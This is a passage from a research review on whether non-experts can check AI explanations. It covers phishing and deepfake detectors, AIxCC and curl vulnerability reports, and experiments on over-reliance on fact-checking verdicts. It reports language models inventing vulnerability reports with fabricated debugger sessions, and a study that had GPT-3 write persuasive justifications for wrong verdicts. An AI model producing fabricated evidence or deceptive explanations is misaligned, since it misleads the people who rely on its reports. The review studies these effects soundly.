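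Another reason urgency is a poor guide is that genuine security alerts are urgent too. In *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models*, Lee (2025) had models list the manipulative elements in each email along with their verdict. The best model classified 97.2% of the emails correctly, so such cues may well help a model that weighs many of them together. But a recipient learns very little from being told that an email "creates a sense of urgency". It is much more useful to show them a link that doesn't match the official domain of the brand in the email, which Lee's framework also covers.

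### Studies of explained phishing warnings

Liu and colleagues tested PiMRef's explanations on 20 volunteers, who each judged ten real emails from other volunteers' inboxes. Five were phishing emails posing as invitations from conferences or journals, and five were genuine account-security notices, which the researchers chose for their urgent tone. Half the volunteers saw only the emails. The other half also saw the claimed identity and the instructions highlighted, with an explanation of the verdict. Volunteers who had the highlights and explanations judged 92% of the emails correctly and took 37 seconds per email, compared with 69% and 50 seconds for those who saw only the emails.

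This is a large gain, and the volunteers were also faster. But all of them had backgrounds in computing and had just taken a five-minute tutorial on phishing, so they probably knew how to read a domain. The study also doesn't report what people did when PiMRef was wrong. Someone who obeyed a correct alert without looking at the address would have scored as well as someone who checked it. To tell the two apart, the study would need to include some emails with false alerts, like the one about the careers talk.

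Other studies measured only what people said they would do or how they rated the explanations. In *APOLLO* (2024), no participant said they would continue to the website after a warning written by a language model, while only 58% chose the safest option, not continuing, after a manually written one. A frightening warning could produce these stated intentions without giving any evidence. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) cautions users to verify the final assessment themselves, but the 30 people in its study only rated the quality of the explanations.

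### When the reasons match the classification

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) asked whether models' explanations of their phishing verdicts draw on the same words in the email that led to those verdicts. They hid many random combinations of the email's words and measured how much each word changed the probability of the model's classification. They did the same for the explanation, then compared the two lists of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and near 0 when they have little in common.

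They used 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails.

| Model | Similarity on phishing emails | Phishing emails classified correctly | Legitimate emails classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 30% | 100% |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 80% | 95% |

The two Llama models called most of the phishing emails legitimate, and their explanations depended on the same words that produced those mistakes. WizardLM-2 caught twice as many phishing emails as Llama 2, but its explanations hardly matched its classifications. These are small, old models and the sample is tiny, so the ranking matters little. But the results illustrate the difference between faithful and checkable explanations. A recipient who somehow knew that Llama 3's explanations were consistent with its classifications would have been more inclined to trust it, even though it missed 14 of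 20 phishing emails.

### Making the program fail

With software, the strongest evidence of a fault is usually an input that makes the fault happen. A written report can describe a dangerous mistake in a program that doesn't contain it. If the report comes with a file that is supposed to crash the program, anyone with a suitable computer can open the file and see whether it does. (The computer settles the question, which also makes code convenient for studying debates between models.)

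DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a system could score for discovering a flaw only if it submitted an input that triggered the flaw through a harness, a small program that feeds data to one part of the software.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which seven teams' systems worked on 53 software projects for about 143 hours. The organisers gave more points to submissions that would save developers more work. An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points, a repair up to 6, and a judgement on someone else's written alert up to 1. A set of correctly linked findings could earn 7 points, but a wrong link could lose a team as many because it would misdirect developers.

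The organisers issued 13 written alerts, eight valid and five invalid. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits confirmed an alert only if they had an input that crashed the program in the place it described, and otherwise submitted nothing. They earned 6.0 and 1.0 points respectively on this task. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement, and so could also reject alerts, earned 9.7 and 8.5. Technical failures affected the scores, but the gap is what one would expect if demonstrations can confirm a flaw but can't rule one out.

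Requiring a demonstration can exclude flaws that are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for a repair only if it had also found a triggering input, which penalised systems that were better at repair than discovery. For the final, the organisers tested each repair against the inputs from all teams. People still had to examine the repairs, because a change can stop one crash without removing its cause.

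Many demonstrations may also show only one flaw. One team's system submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, so counting the inputs would greatly exaggerate how bad the program was.

### Invented and genuine reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. A small group of maintainers assesses every report of a security flaw in it. Their experience shows what happens when reports come without a working demonstration, and how much is left to decide even with one.

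In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, examined one of the invented reports that language models used to produce. It described a faulty function and included a session from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. The function didn't exist, the reported crash hadn't happened, and the debugger session was fabricated, including the memory contents it showed. The session would probably have been the most convincing part to a lay reader, but a reader can't rely on a record of a test until somebody repeats the test.

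In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that the curl project received three or four security reports a week and that most did not identify security problems. Assessing one could take several people hours or days. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

In October 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had been practically gone since spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. These reports were typically accurate and often came with good demonstrations, but they were far too long and there were too many. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes a period with about ten new submissions a day.

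In November the curl project received 45 findings from OSS-Scanner, a service run by the AI company Anthropic, with code to reproduce them. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged that three were not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

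So 41 of the 45 findings identified real problems, but only five were the security flaws that the service had announced. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for low-severity flaws, which reduced the count of security flaws somewhat. Even so, a lay reader who ran the demonstrations and saw curl misbehave repeatedly would have greatly overestimated the danger. As with the email from the personal account, the evidence was sound but didn't support the verdict.

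### What a non-programmer can confirm

Someone who can't read code can still confirm that a program fails on a suspect input. The test is more informative if they also run the program on an ordinary input, which should work, and run a repaired version on the suspect input, which should no longer cause a failure. If the program crashes on the ordinary input, the test setup may be faulty. They should use a disposable test machine, or watch someone else run the test, because the program or the input may be harmful.

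Non-programmers can't confirm that the test is genuine. A script can print "crash" without running the program, and they would see the same message either way. They also can't tell whether the failure matters for security or, as with the backwards finding, which behaviour is correct.

For these questions they can look for a verdict from people who know the program. curl has made this easier by handling reports of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, as Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), so anyone can look up what the maintainers decided. Looking up their decision is like calling the bank. The reader has to trust the maintainers instead of the model, but has much better grounds for doing so.

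A program can also be untrustworthy because it does something its user never agreed to. For example, a torch app might send a phone's contact list to an unknown company. The evidence could be a record of the app's network traffic, which some phones and home routers can display. The user can check whether the connections appear when the app runs and stop when it is off, and can look up who owns the addresses it connects to. The record has to come from the user's own device because a model can generate a fake one.

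Unexpected traffic is still ambiguous, because ordinary apps also contact servers for updates, advertising and error reports, and encryption usually hides what they send. A record with no unexpected traffic doesn't show that the app is safe either, because it covers only the time when somebody was monitoring the app.

### Visible flaws in images

An explanation of why a picture is fake usually points to something in it, such as a hand with six fingers or a shop sign in nonsense letters. Lay readers can look for the flaw themselves, but the explanation fails if the flaw isn't there, if genuine photographs have it too, or if the fake has no visible flaw.

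Models do invent flaws. *ThinkFake* (2025) cites research in which models often hallucinated when asked directly to explain what was wrong with an image. *INSIGHT* (2025) warns that a well-written description may refer to something that isn't in the image, and has a second model check each description against the image before the user reads it. That may catch some invented details, but the second model can also make mistakes.

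Readers can catch some errors in machine-written image descriptions without help. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), 40 volunteers judged such descriptions, with 15 seconds for each. Some errors were obvious, such as calling a sky cloudless when it wasn't, and others were hard to spot. An explanation is therefore easier to check if it names one object and gives its location. To check "the lighting is inconsistent," a reader has to search the whole picture and may still be unsure.

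Some images contain very little detail for a reader to check. *VERITAS* (Srivastava, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2025) generates written explanations for images of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of an icon. It uses techniques that enlarge images by filling in missing detail, so a reader can't easily tell whether a described flaw was in the original image or came from the enlargement.

The flaws people notice also only partly match what detectors use. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 52 generated images to 100 people, who marked one or two suspicious points in each and wrote down why. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the regions that influenced several detectors. Across the kinds of reason people gave, the best cosine similarity between marks and maps ranged from 0.18 for unnaturally blurred backgrounds to 0.43 for odd behaviour by famous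 people.

All 52 images were fake, and the participants had to find something. The survey can't show how often they would have marked equally suspicious points in genuine photographs.

Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) assembled a million images for *XPlainVerse*, 470,000 real and 530,000 manipulated, and discarded edits that had failed or had changed too much else in the image. Raters called the remaining edited images manipulated 46.1% of the time and real 44.9% of the time, and they judged genuine photographs in much the same way. If people see signs of manipulation about as often in real photographs as in edited ones, their impression that something looks wrong is very weak evidence that an image was edited.

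The same team found that recent generators have also largely eliminated the statistical traces that earlier detectors relied on. When they trained one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, on images from some generators and tested it on images from others, its F1 score fell from 96% to 25%. They conclude that detectors should look for implausible content, such as impossible geometry. Laypeople can also see such flaws, but better generators will presumably make them rarer too.

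### What LayLens and XPlainVerse measure

*LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tries to help lay readers by having a second model rewrite a detector's technical account of a fake image in plain language. Fifteen participants each examined ten images with both versions. They preferred the simplified version in 65.3% of cases and found it significantly easier to understand (p = 0.000003) and clearer (p = 0.01), but they did not rate it as significantly more accurate (p = 0.30).

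Even that last result only measures how accurate the explanations seemed. All ten images were fake, so the participants were not tested on telling fake images from real ones. Afterwards, 80% said they felt more confident about detecting deepfakes, but the study doesn't show that they had become better at it, and explanations that are easy to read can still mislead.

LayLens also shows a picture of what the original might have looked like, next to the uploaded image. Participants found this helpful in 69.3% of cases. But an image generator makes this picture from the detector's description of what is wrong, so it isn't evidence that the uploaded image was altered. If the detector wrongly suspects that a teddy bear was added, the user will see a convincing picture without the teddy bear that looks like an earlier copy.

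XPlainVerse provides reference explanations on a much larger scale, with a technical and a simple explanation for each manipulated image. Models generated nearly all of them. For each technical explanation, the model received the fake, the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences. This makes the explanation more likely to name the right object. It may also make the explanation harder to check, because a reader who has only the fake may not be able to see a difference that was obvious beside the original.

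Raters preferred the simple explanations to the technical ones for general users, by 46.5% to 38.3%, and the technical ones for technical users, by 73.9% to 7.5%. They also preferred the machine-written technical explanations to human-written ones, by 61.8% to 30.0%.

A contest at the ACM Multimedia conference used these references to score new systems. As Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, each system had to label 200,000 images as real or fake and write a technical and a simple explanation for each. The final score was

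M = ½D + ½(0.4R + 0.6G).

D measures how well the system told real images from fake ones. R averages the scores for the two explanations, one technical and one simple. The technical explanation's score depends on how similar its meaning is to the reference text, while the simple one's score is 70% similarity and 30% readability. G measures whether the technical explanation names the same objects and visual evidence as its reference.

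The simple explanation counts for ½ × 0.4 × ½, or 10%, of the total score, all of it for matching the reference and being easy to read. G, the part meant to catch explanations that cite the wrong object, doesn't cover the simple explanation. A system could therefore give lay readers a fluent reason based on something that isn't in the picture and lose very little of its score.

G is an improvement on similarity alone, but it still compares the system's explanation with a reference. A language model extracts the objects and the evidence from both and checks whether each supports the other. A system's score therefore rises if it repeats a nonexistent flaw from the reference, and falls if it reports a real flaw that the reference omits. The winning team, Pixel Sleuth, scored 0.94 for detection, 0.53 for naming the right objects and 0.42 for the right evidence. The last two scores are close to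 the level of agreement between people. When five annotators described the same ten images for XPlainVerse, their agreement on these measures was only 0.50 and 0.44. An image can evidently have several reasonable explanations, and a reference contains only some of them.

None of these scores measures whether a reader can check an explanation or would notice if it were wrong. The ratings measure preference, and the contest mostly measures similarity to a text. The organisers list as future work testing whether explanations help users verify a prediction.

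### Earlier copies and provenance records

The annotators and models behind XPlainVerse had the original photograph next to the fake, and lay readers would benefit from the same. A reverse image search can sometimes find the original. If a model labels a photograph of a square as fake because someone added a crowd, a link to an older copy without the crowd is far better evidence than a remark about shadows, because the reader can compare the two photographs and check when each appeared.

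An earlier copy can also show that a genuine photograph has a false caption. If a picture of a flood was already online three years ago, it doesn't show last week's storm, and examining its pixels wouldn't have revealed that. For a recording, the most useful copy is often the full version, which shows what came before and after the clip. The reader still has to confirm the dates on a site that the model doesn't control. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because new photographs and newly generated images both lack one.

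Content Credentials, a standard from an industry coalition called C2PA, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed provenance record to an image file, listing how it made or changed the image. The reader's software can check the signature and detect later tampering. A valid record that names an image generator is strong evidence that the picture is not a photograph, and the reader doesn't have to judge details such as shadows or fingers. But the reader has to trust whoever signed the record, and a camera's valid signature doesn't rule out a staged scene. A missing record is not evidence of forgery, since many devices never create one and a screenshot doesn't preserve it.

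## Deciding what to show the reader: the verdict, the reasoning or the evidence

A system that has checked a claim could show the reader its search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict. But a wrong verdict can mislead people who would have judged the claim correctly without it. Several experiments have compared how people respond when they see a system's conclusions and when they see only the evidence it found.

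### Ten ways to show one fact-check

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, using their fact-checking model to assist human raters. The model had done worse than people working alone on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where it was least confident, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could still help the raters.

The researchers recruited raters online and split them into ten groups, with an average of 72 people each. One group checked the sentences without the assistant but could search the web. Another also saw the assistant's search queries and results, and a third saw these plus the word-for-word quotations it had selected from web pages. Six groups saw different combinations of its reasoning, its judgments and its confidence. The last group saw a one-turn debate, consisting of two complete fact-checks with opposite conclusions. The researchers warned the assisted groups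 in several places that the information could be misleading.

On the 280 sentences, unassisted raters were right 67.3% of the time. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but only the lower figure fits the other results.) Raters who saw only search results were right 68.7% of the time. Those who saw search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and this was the only version that raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.023).

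The gain came mainly from sentences that the assistant had rated correctly, where the search results and quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences that the assistant had rated wrongly, raters scored 64.0% with this evidence and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference. The evidence did no harm there, perhaps because the assistant can find a good source and then misread it. A rater who sees the quotation without the assistant's interpretation may read it correctly.

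Adding the reasoning and judgments helped raters more when the assistant was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who saw them were right on 86% of the sentences the assistant had rated correctly. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies only about 45% accuracy on the sentences the assistant had rated incorrectly, well below the 61.5% of unassisted raters. Showing only a judgment and a confidence score also made raters significantly worse on the sentences the assistant got wrong.

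The debate had no significant effect, and overall accuracy with it was 64.9%. Raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it. They also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The researchers compared nine versions with the unassisted group. If the versions made no difference, at least one of the nine comparisons would reach p = 0.023 by chance roughly one time in six, or more often. Accuracy was also not significantly higher with quotations alone than with the reasoning and judgments added. But on sentences the assistant got wrong, the harm from adding the reasoning and judgments is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

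### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without assistance, the raters now judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference.

The practised raters were already doing about as well alone as the earlier raters had done with quotations. They had presumably learned what to search for and which sources to use, which the assistant had been doing for them. Some of the improvement may also have come from weaker raters leaving the pool. But the assistant's conclusions could still mislead them, and their accuracy fell to 70.0% when they saw its full output, including its confidence.

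Someone who gets a suspicious email once a month is probably more like the earlier raters, so quotations may still help them. Professional moderators may need something different.

### Where the 91.3% comes from

The highest accuracy that Jain and colleagues report is 91.3%, but this is the accuracy of a combined system on all 1,918 sentences. In that system, the assistant alone decided the 1,638 sentences on which its confidence was above 0.62. Its overall results imply that it was right on about 92.4% of these. For the other 280, the system used the majority vote of several raters who had seen the search results and quotations, and this vote was right 84.5% of the time. Together, that gives

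(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.845) / 1,918 ≈ 0.91.

The assistant alone scored 87.7%, and combining it with unassisted raters raised this to 89.3%. However, the raters decided only about 15% of the sentences, and they did so by vote. An individual rater in that round was right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, which is a better guide to how a single reader would do on hard cases. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the 91.3% may be slightly too high.

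### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. The crowdworkers were split into groups of 16. One group saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, another saw a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict, and a third saw both. A fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

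ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants judged claims correctly, in per cent.

| What participants saw | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Retrieved passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 43 |

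Overall, people shown passages were right 73% of the time, and people shown an explanation were right 74% of the time. Those with an explanation were also faster, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 for those with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people shown its explanation were right less often than people who had no help.

Which of the two is better on average depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of claims it gets right, the two are equally good when

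0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.70. ChatGPT was only slightly above this level, which is why the averages were so close. The same calculation for Jain and colleagues' assistant, comparing quotations with the version that added reasoning and judgments, gives about 0.74. On the 280 low-confidence sentences the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, so quotations alone should do better there. Jain and colleagues also found that some of the other versions did better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

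These estimates are rough because they assume that people's accuracy in each column stays the same as the model improves. People who rarely see an error may check less, which would lower their accuracy when the verdict is wrong.

Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had reached their decisions. Those who correctly overruled an explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For example, one claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York City. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes this obvious, so readers may have fewer chances to catch a wrong verdict this way.

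### Persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts

Those experiments used models' unintended mistakes. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) deliberately had GPT-3 justify wrong verdicts. They gave it true headlines followed by "This is FALSE because" and false headlines followed by "This is TRUE because", and it completed the sentences.

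In the news part of the experiment, 589 people rated 20 headlines each on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from the AI system and could revise their rating. Some people saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation. In both groups, some of the feedback was honest and some was deceptive.

A deceptive verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the deceptive verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanation made it considerably larger.

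Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. People who already lean towards the right answer have less room to change their ratings when honest feedback agrees with them, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison.

Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. Participants rated their belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower after these explanations than after valid ones. The difference for true headlines was not significant. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic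 were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied ED2D, a system in which teams of GPT-4o agents debate whether a claim is true. The debaters can use evidence from Wikipedia, and a panel of other agents decides the winner. ED2D correctly classified about 78% of 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes.

The researchers then recruited 200 people. Half judged claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and half judged claims it had misclassified. Within each half, groups of 25 saw the claim alone, the claim with ED2D's verdict and debate, the claim with the Snopes article, or the claim with both. Each person judged ten true and ten false claims. They knew that some explanations might be unreliable, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

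| Shown with the claim | False claims, ED2D right | False claims, ED2D wrong | True claims, ED2D right | True claims, ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.6 | 59.6 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| ED2D | 80.4 | 42.0 | 81.2 | 52.0 |
| Snopes | 85.6 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 82.8 |
| ED2D and Snopes | 88.0 | 68.0 | 92.4 | 75.6 |

When ED2D was right, it helped people nearly as much as professional fact-checkers did. When it was wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on both kinds of claim. Showing people a correct Snopes article as well only partly offset this. On false claims, people who saw both the article and the mistaken debate were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those who saw only the article. People who saw only the mistaken debate were also more willing to share the false claims than those who saw no explanation.

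ED2D's readers saw arguments and evidence for both sides, but a wrong verdict still misled them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the opposing fact-checks did no significant harm. Only ED2D announced a winner, but the two experiments also used different claims and kinds of debate, so we can't tell whether the announcement was responsible.

### Showing the verdict with evidence one click away

A verdict may do less harm if readers can easily open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty score, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group got no explanation, a second got an explanation of the verdict, and a third got an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain.

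Participants followed 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The explanations made no significant difference to either figure, but they did make people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups with one.

This is far more checking than in the earlier studies Warren and colleagues cite, where only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped. But the task also encouraged caution, since participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, and could reject a wrong verdict without committing to the opposite answer. And because everyone saw a verdict, the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done without one.

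### Why people accept wrong verdicts

Researchers disagree about why people over-rely on AI, and the different causes they propose suggest different remedies. Fok and Weld argue that most AI explanations can't be verified, which suggests giving people something they can check. That seems necessary, but most participants in Si and colleagues' study went along with ChatGPT's explanation when it was wrong, even though they could have checked it against the passages beside it.

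Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's answer against what they stand to gain. Suppose the system is right with probability p and a correct answer is worth b to the reader. The reader can then gain at most (1 − p)b on average by checking. If the effort outweighs that gain, it is reasonable to accept the answer unchecked.

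They tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI system that was usually right. In some conditions, the system also drew its proposed path, which went through a wall whenever its answer was wrong.

The drawn path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. It made no clear difference in the smaller ones, which took less effort to solve. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the drawn path but were much harder to follow, and people over-relied on the system as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the system coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

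People also over-relied less when each correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. With a system that is wrong a fifth of the time, checking could earn them at most an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, and 0.2 cents at the lower rate.

Jain and colleagues did not find that money had this effect. They offered to double raters' hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and judgments still over-relied on them. One possible reason is that many of them could not reach 80%. Another is that looking closely at a maze is enough to find the right answer, whereas someone can read a web page carefully and still misjudge the claim.

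Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people form a general impression of how good an AI system is and use it to decide how much to follow the system, rather than evaluating each explanation. If so, the remedy is to make people think at the moment of decision, which the researchers call cognitive forcing.

In one experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

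When the system was wrong, people shown its explanation from the start picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. People given one of the three forcing designs picked it 27% of the time. People without the system were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the loss. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

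Forcing also brought no overall gain. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped them when the system was wrong, it must have made them somewhat less accurate when the system was right. People also found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately.

Verifiability alone can't easily explain these results, because the explanation was the same in every design and only its timing changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues can explain them by treating forcing as a change in how much effort thinking takes. But neither the effort of checking nor a failure to engage easily explains a result from Si and colleagues, who showed participants passages and an explanation together. Those participants spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages, so they had apparently made the effort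 to read. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages alone. With 16 people per group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a verdict may also affect how people read the evidence next to it, and making the evidence easier to check would not be enough.

### What it costs to withhold the verdict

Withholding the verdict protects readers from its errors, but it slows them down and leads them to reject some correct conclusions. Si and colleagues' figures suggest that, for every 100 claims, showing passages instead of ChatGPT's explanations would prevent about four mistakes on claims that ChatGPT got wrong but cause about six on claims that it got right, and would take readers two and a half hours longer. With a less accurate model, showing passages would lead to fewer mistakes overall but still take more time.

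A developer could show the verdict only when the system is confident, and otherwise show just the evidence. This requires a confidence score that tracks accuracy, and some confident verdicts will still be wrong. Jain and colleagues' assistant was confident about 1,638 sentences and wrong on roughly 125 of them. Readers would see these wrong verdicts, and the experiments suggest that many would accept them.

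It's also hard to withhold a verdict when all the evidence supports it. Jain and colleagues' assistant searched for evidence for and against each claim, so its quotations could leave the question open. But if a system responds to the ICANN email by showing the owner ICANN's warning about icann-support.org, the owner will know the system's verdict, even if it never uses the word "fraudulent". Even then, the developer can put the evidence first and make it quick to check.

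How much checking a system should ask of readers depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An extra minute and a half is reasonable before paying a renewal fee to a stranger. Few people would spend that long on every email, so if a mail filter showed evidence without a verdict, its users would probably leave most of the evidence unread.

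## Wording the explanation for people without expertise

Lay readers can only test evidence they understand, so explanations for them have to use plain language. But people tend to believe a text more when it is easy to read, and they feel less need to ask anyone else about it, which psychologists call the easiness effect. A developer who rewords a technical verdict therefore has to make the evidence clear without making the reader overconfident.

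### The easiness effect

Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe one of their early experiments on the effect, in which non-experts read short texts that argued for causal claims in medicine. One version of each text kept many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. The medical question was equally complex in both versions, and judging it reliably would have required an expert. After reading the easier version, people agreed more with the claim, trusted their own judgment of it more and were less keen to consult an expert.

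In 2017 Scharrer's group got a similar result with real articles. People agreed more with claims from articles written for the public than with claims from articles written for experts. According to The Psychologist, readers of the popular articles admitted they weren't fully confident, but they were less likely to say they needed an expert. Scharrer's team thinks jargon reminds people how complex a topic is, and that readers who understand an easy text conclude that the topic isn't very hard.

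Text simplified by AI may benefit in the same way. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a blinded trial from August 2026, people who didn't know AI was involved rated a radiologist's report higher for trust when an AI system had simplified it. According to the paper, these ratings may partly reflect how smoothly the text reads, and don't show that the diagnosis is more reliable.

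Researchers have tried several ways to counter the easiness effect, with limited success. Scharrer and colleagues report that telling readers a claim is controversial, or that its topic is very complex, only weakens the effect. Easy texts keep their persuasive advantage even when they come from an obviously unreliable source. In an experiment with 41 medical laypeople, Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler labelled some texts with a warning that independent fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings made readers more sceptical but did not reduce the easy texts' advantage.

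Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, tested whether explaining the easiness effect to people in advance would reduce it. They showed 179 university students animated summaries of four psychology studies, worded either for the public or for researchers. Some students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video about the effect and how to resist it. On a scale from 1 to 7, students found the plain summaries more trustworthy than the scientific ones (5.16 against 4.56) and felt better able to judge whether the study was right (3.52 against 3.11). The video made no significant difference to either rating.

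The effect doesn't always appear. The plain summaries did not make Salzmann's students significantly more willing to decide without further information. Salzmann and colleagues also cite an experiment comparing easy wording with a scientific style, in which only the scientific style made texts more credible. When Scharrer and colleagues tested 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change, easy wording mattered only for claims that agreed with this belief. If that small study is right, plain wording is most dangerous when a wrong verdict confirms what the reader already suspects.

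Explanations need to be easy to read, or laypeople can't check them. General warnings about AI don't seem to be enough. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people in which information about the risks of language models lowered trust in the models but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on them. It may be more useful to tell readers what a particular piece of evidence doesn't establish.

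### Judging the claim or judging the source

Some verdicts depend on facts that laypeople cannot test. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people wanted to know whether the new mRNA vaccines could have long-term effects on their genes. Scientists agreed that the vaccines could not. But as *Informed trust in science* points out, it was reasonable to wonder how anyone could rule this out for such a new vaccine, and many people online claimed that the harm was real or possible.

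The psychologists Rainer Bromme and Susan Goldman distinguish between two questions laypeople can ask, what is true and whom to believe. To answer the first, people have to evaluate the claim itself, and they often lack the knowledge to do so. Bromme and Goldman call this the public's bounded understanding of science. *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* notes that people often can't observe things like genes or nanoparticles directly, so one solution is to decide which experts to rely on. *Constraints and Affordances of Online Engagement With Scientific Information* says that people consider whether an expert has relevant knowledge, follows professional rules and cares about others' interests.

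A reader can judge what is true by repeating the arithmetic of the GRIM test, but for the vaccine claim a model can only help the reader decide whom to believe. It can name the medicines regulators that have examined the question and tell the reader where to find their conclusions. The reader can confirm that the regulators exist, that they don't work for the manufacturer and that they hold the view the model attributes to them, but can't confirm that they are right.

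The explanation should tell readers that understanding a statement is different from checking it. A simple account of the biology, such as "mRNA never enters the cell nucleus, where your genes are", is easy to follow and may leave them feeling that they have checked it.

Readers can also pick the wrong authority. *Who Speaks for Science?* warns that someone who trusts science in general is easily misled by a person who falsely claims to speak for it.

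### Lateral reading

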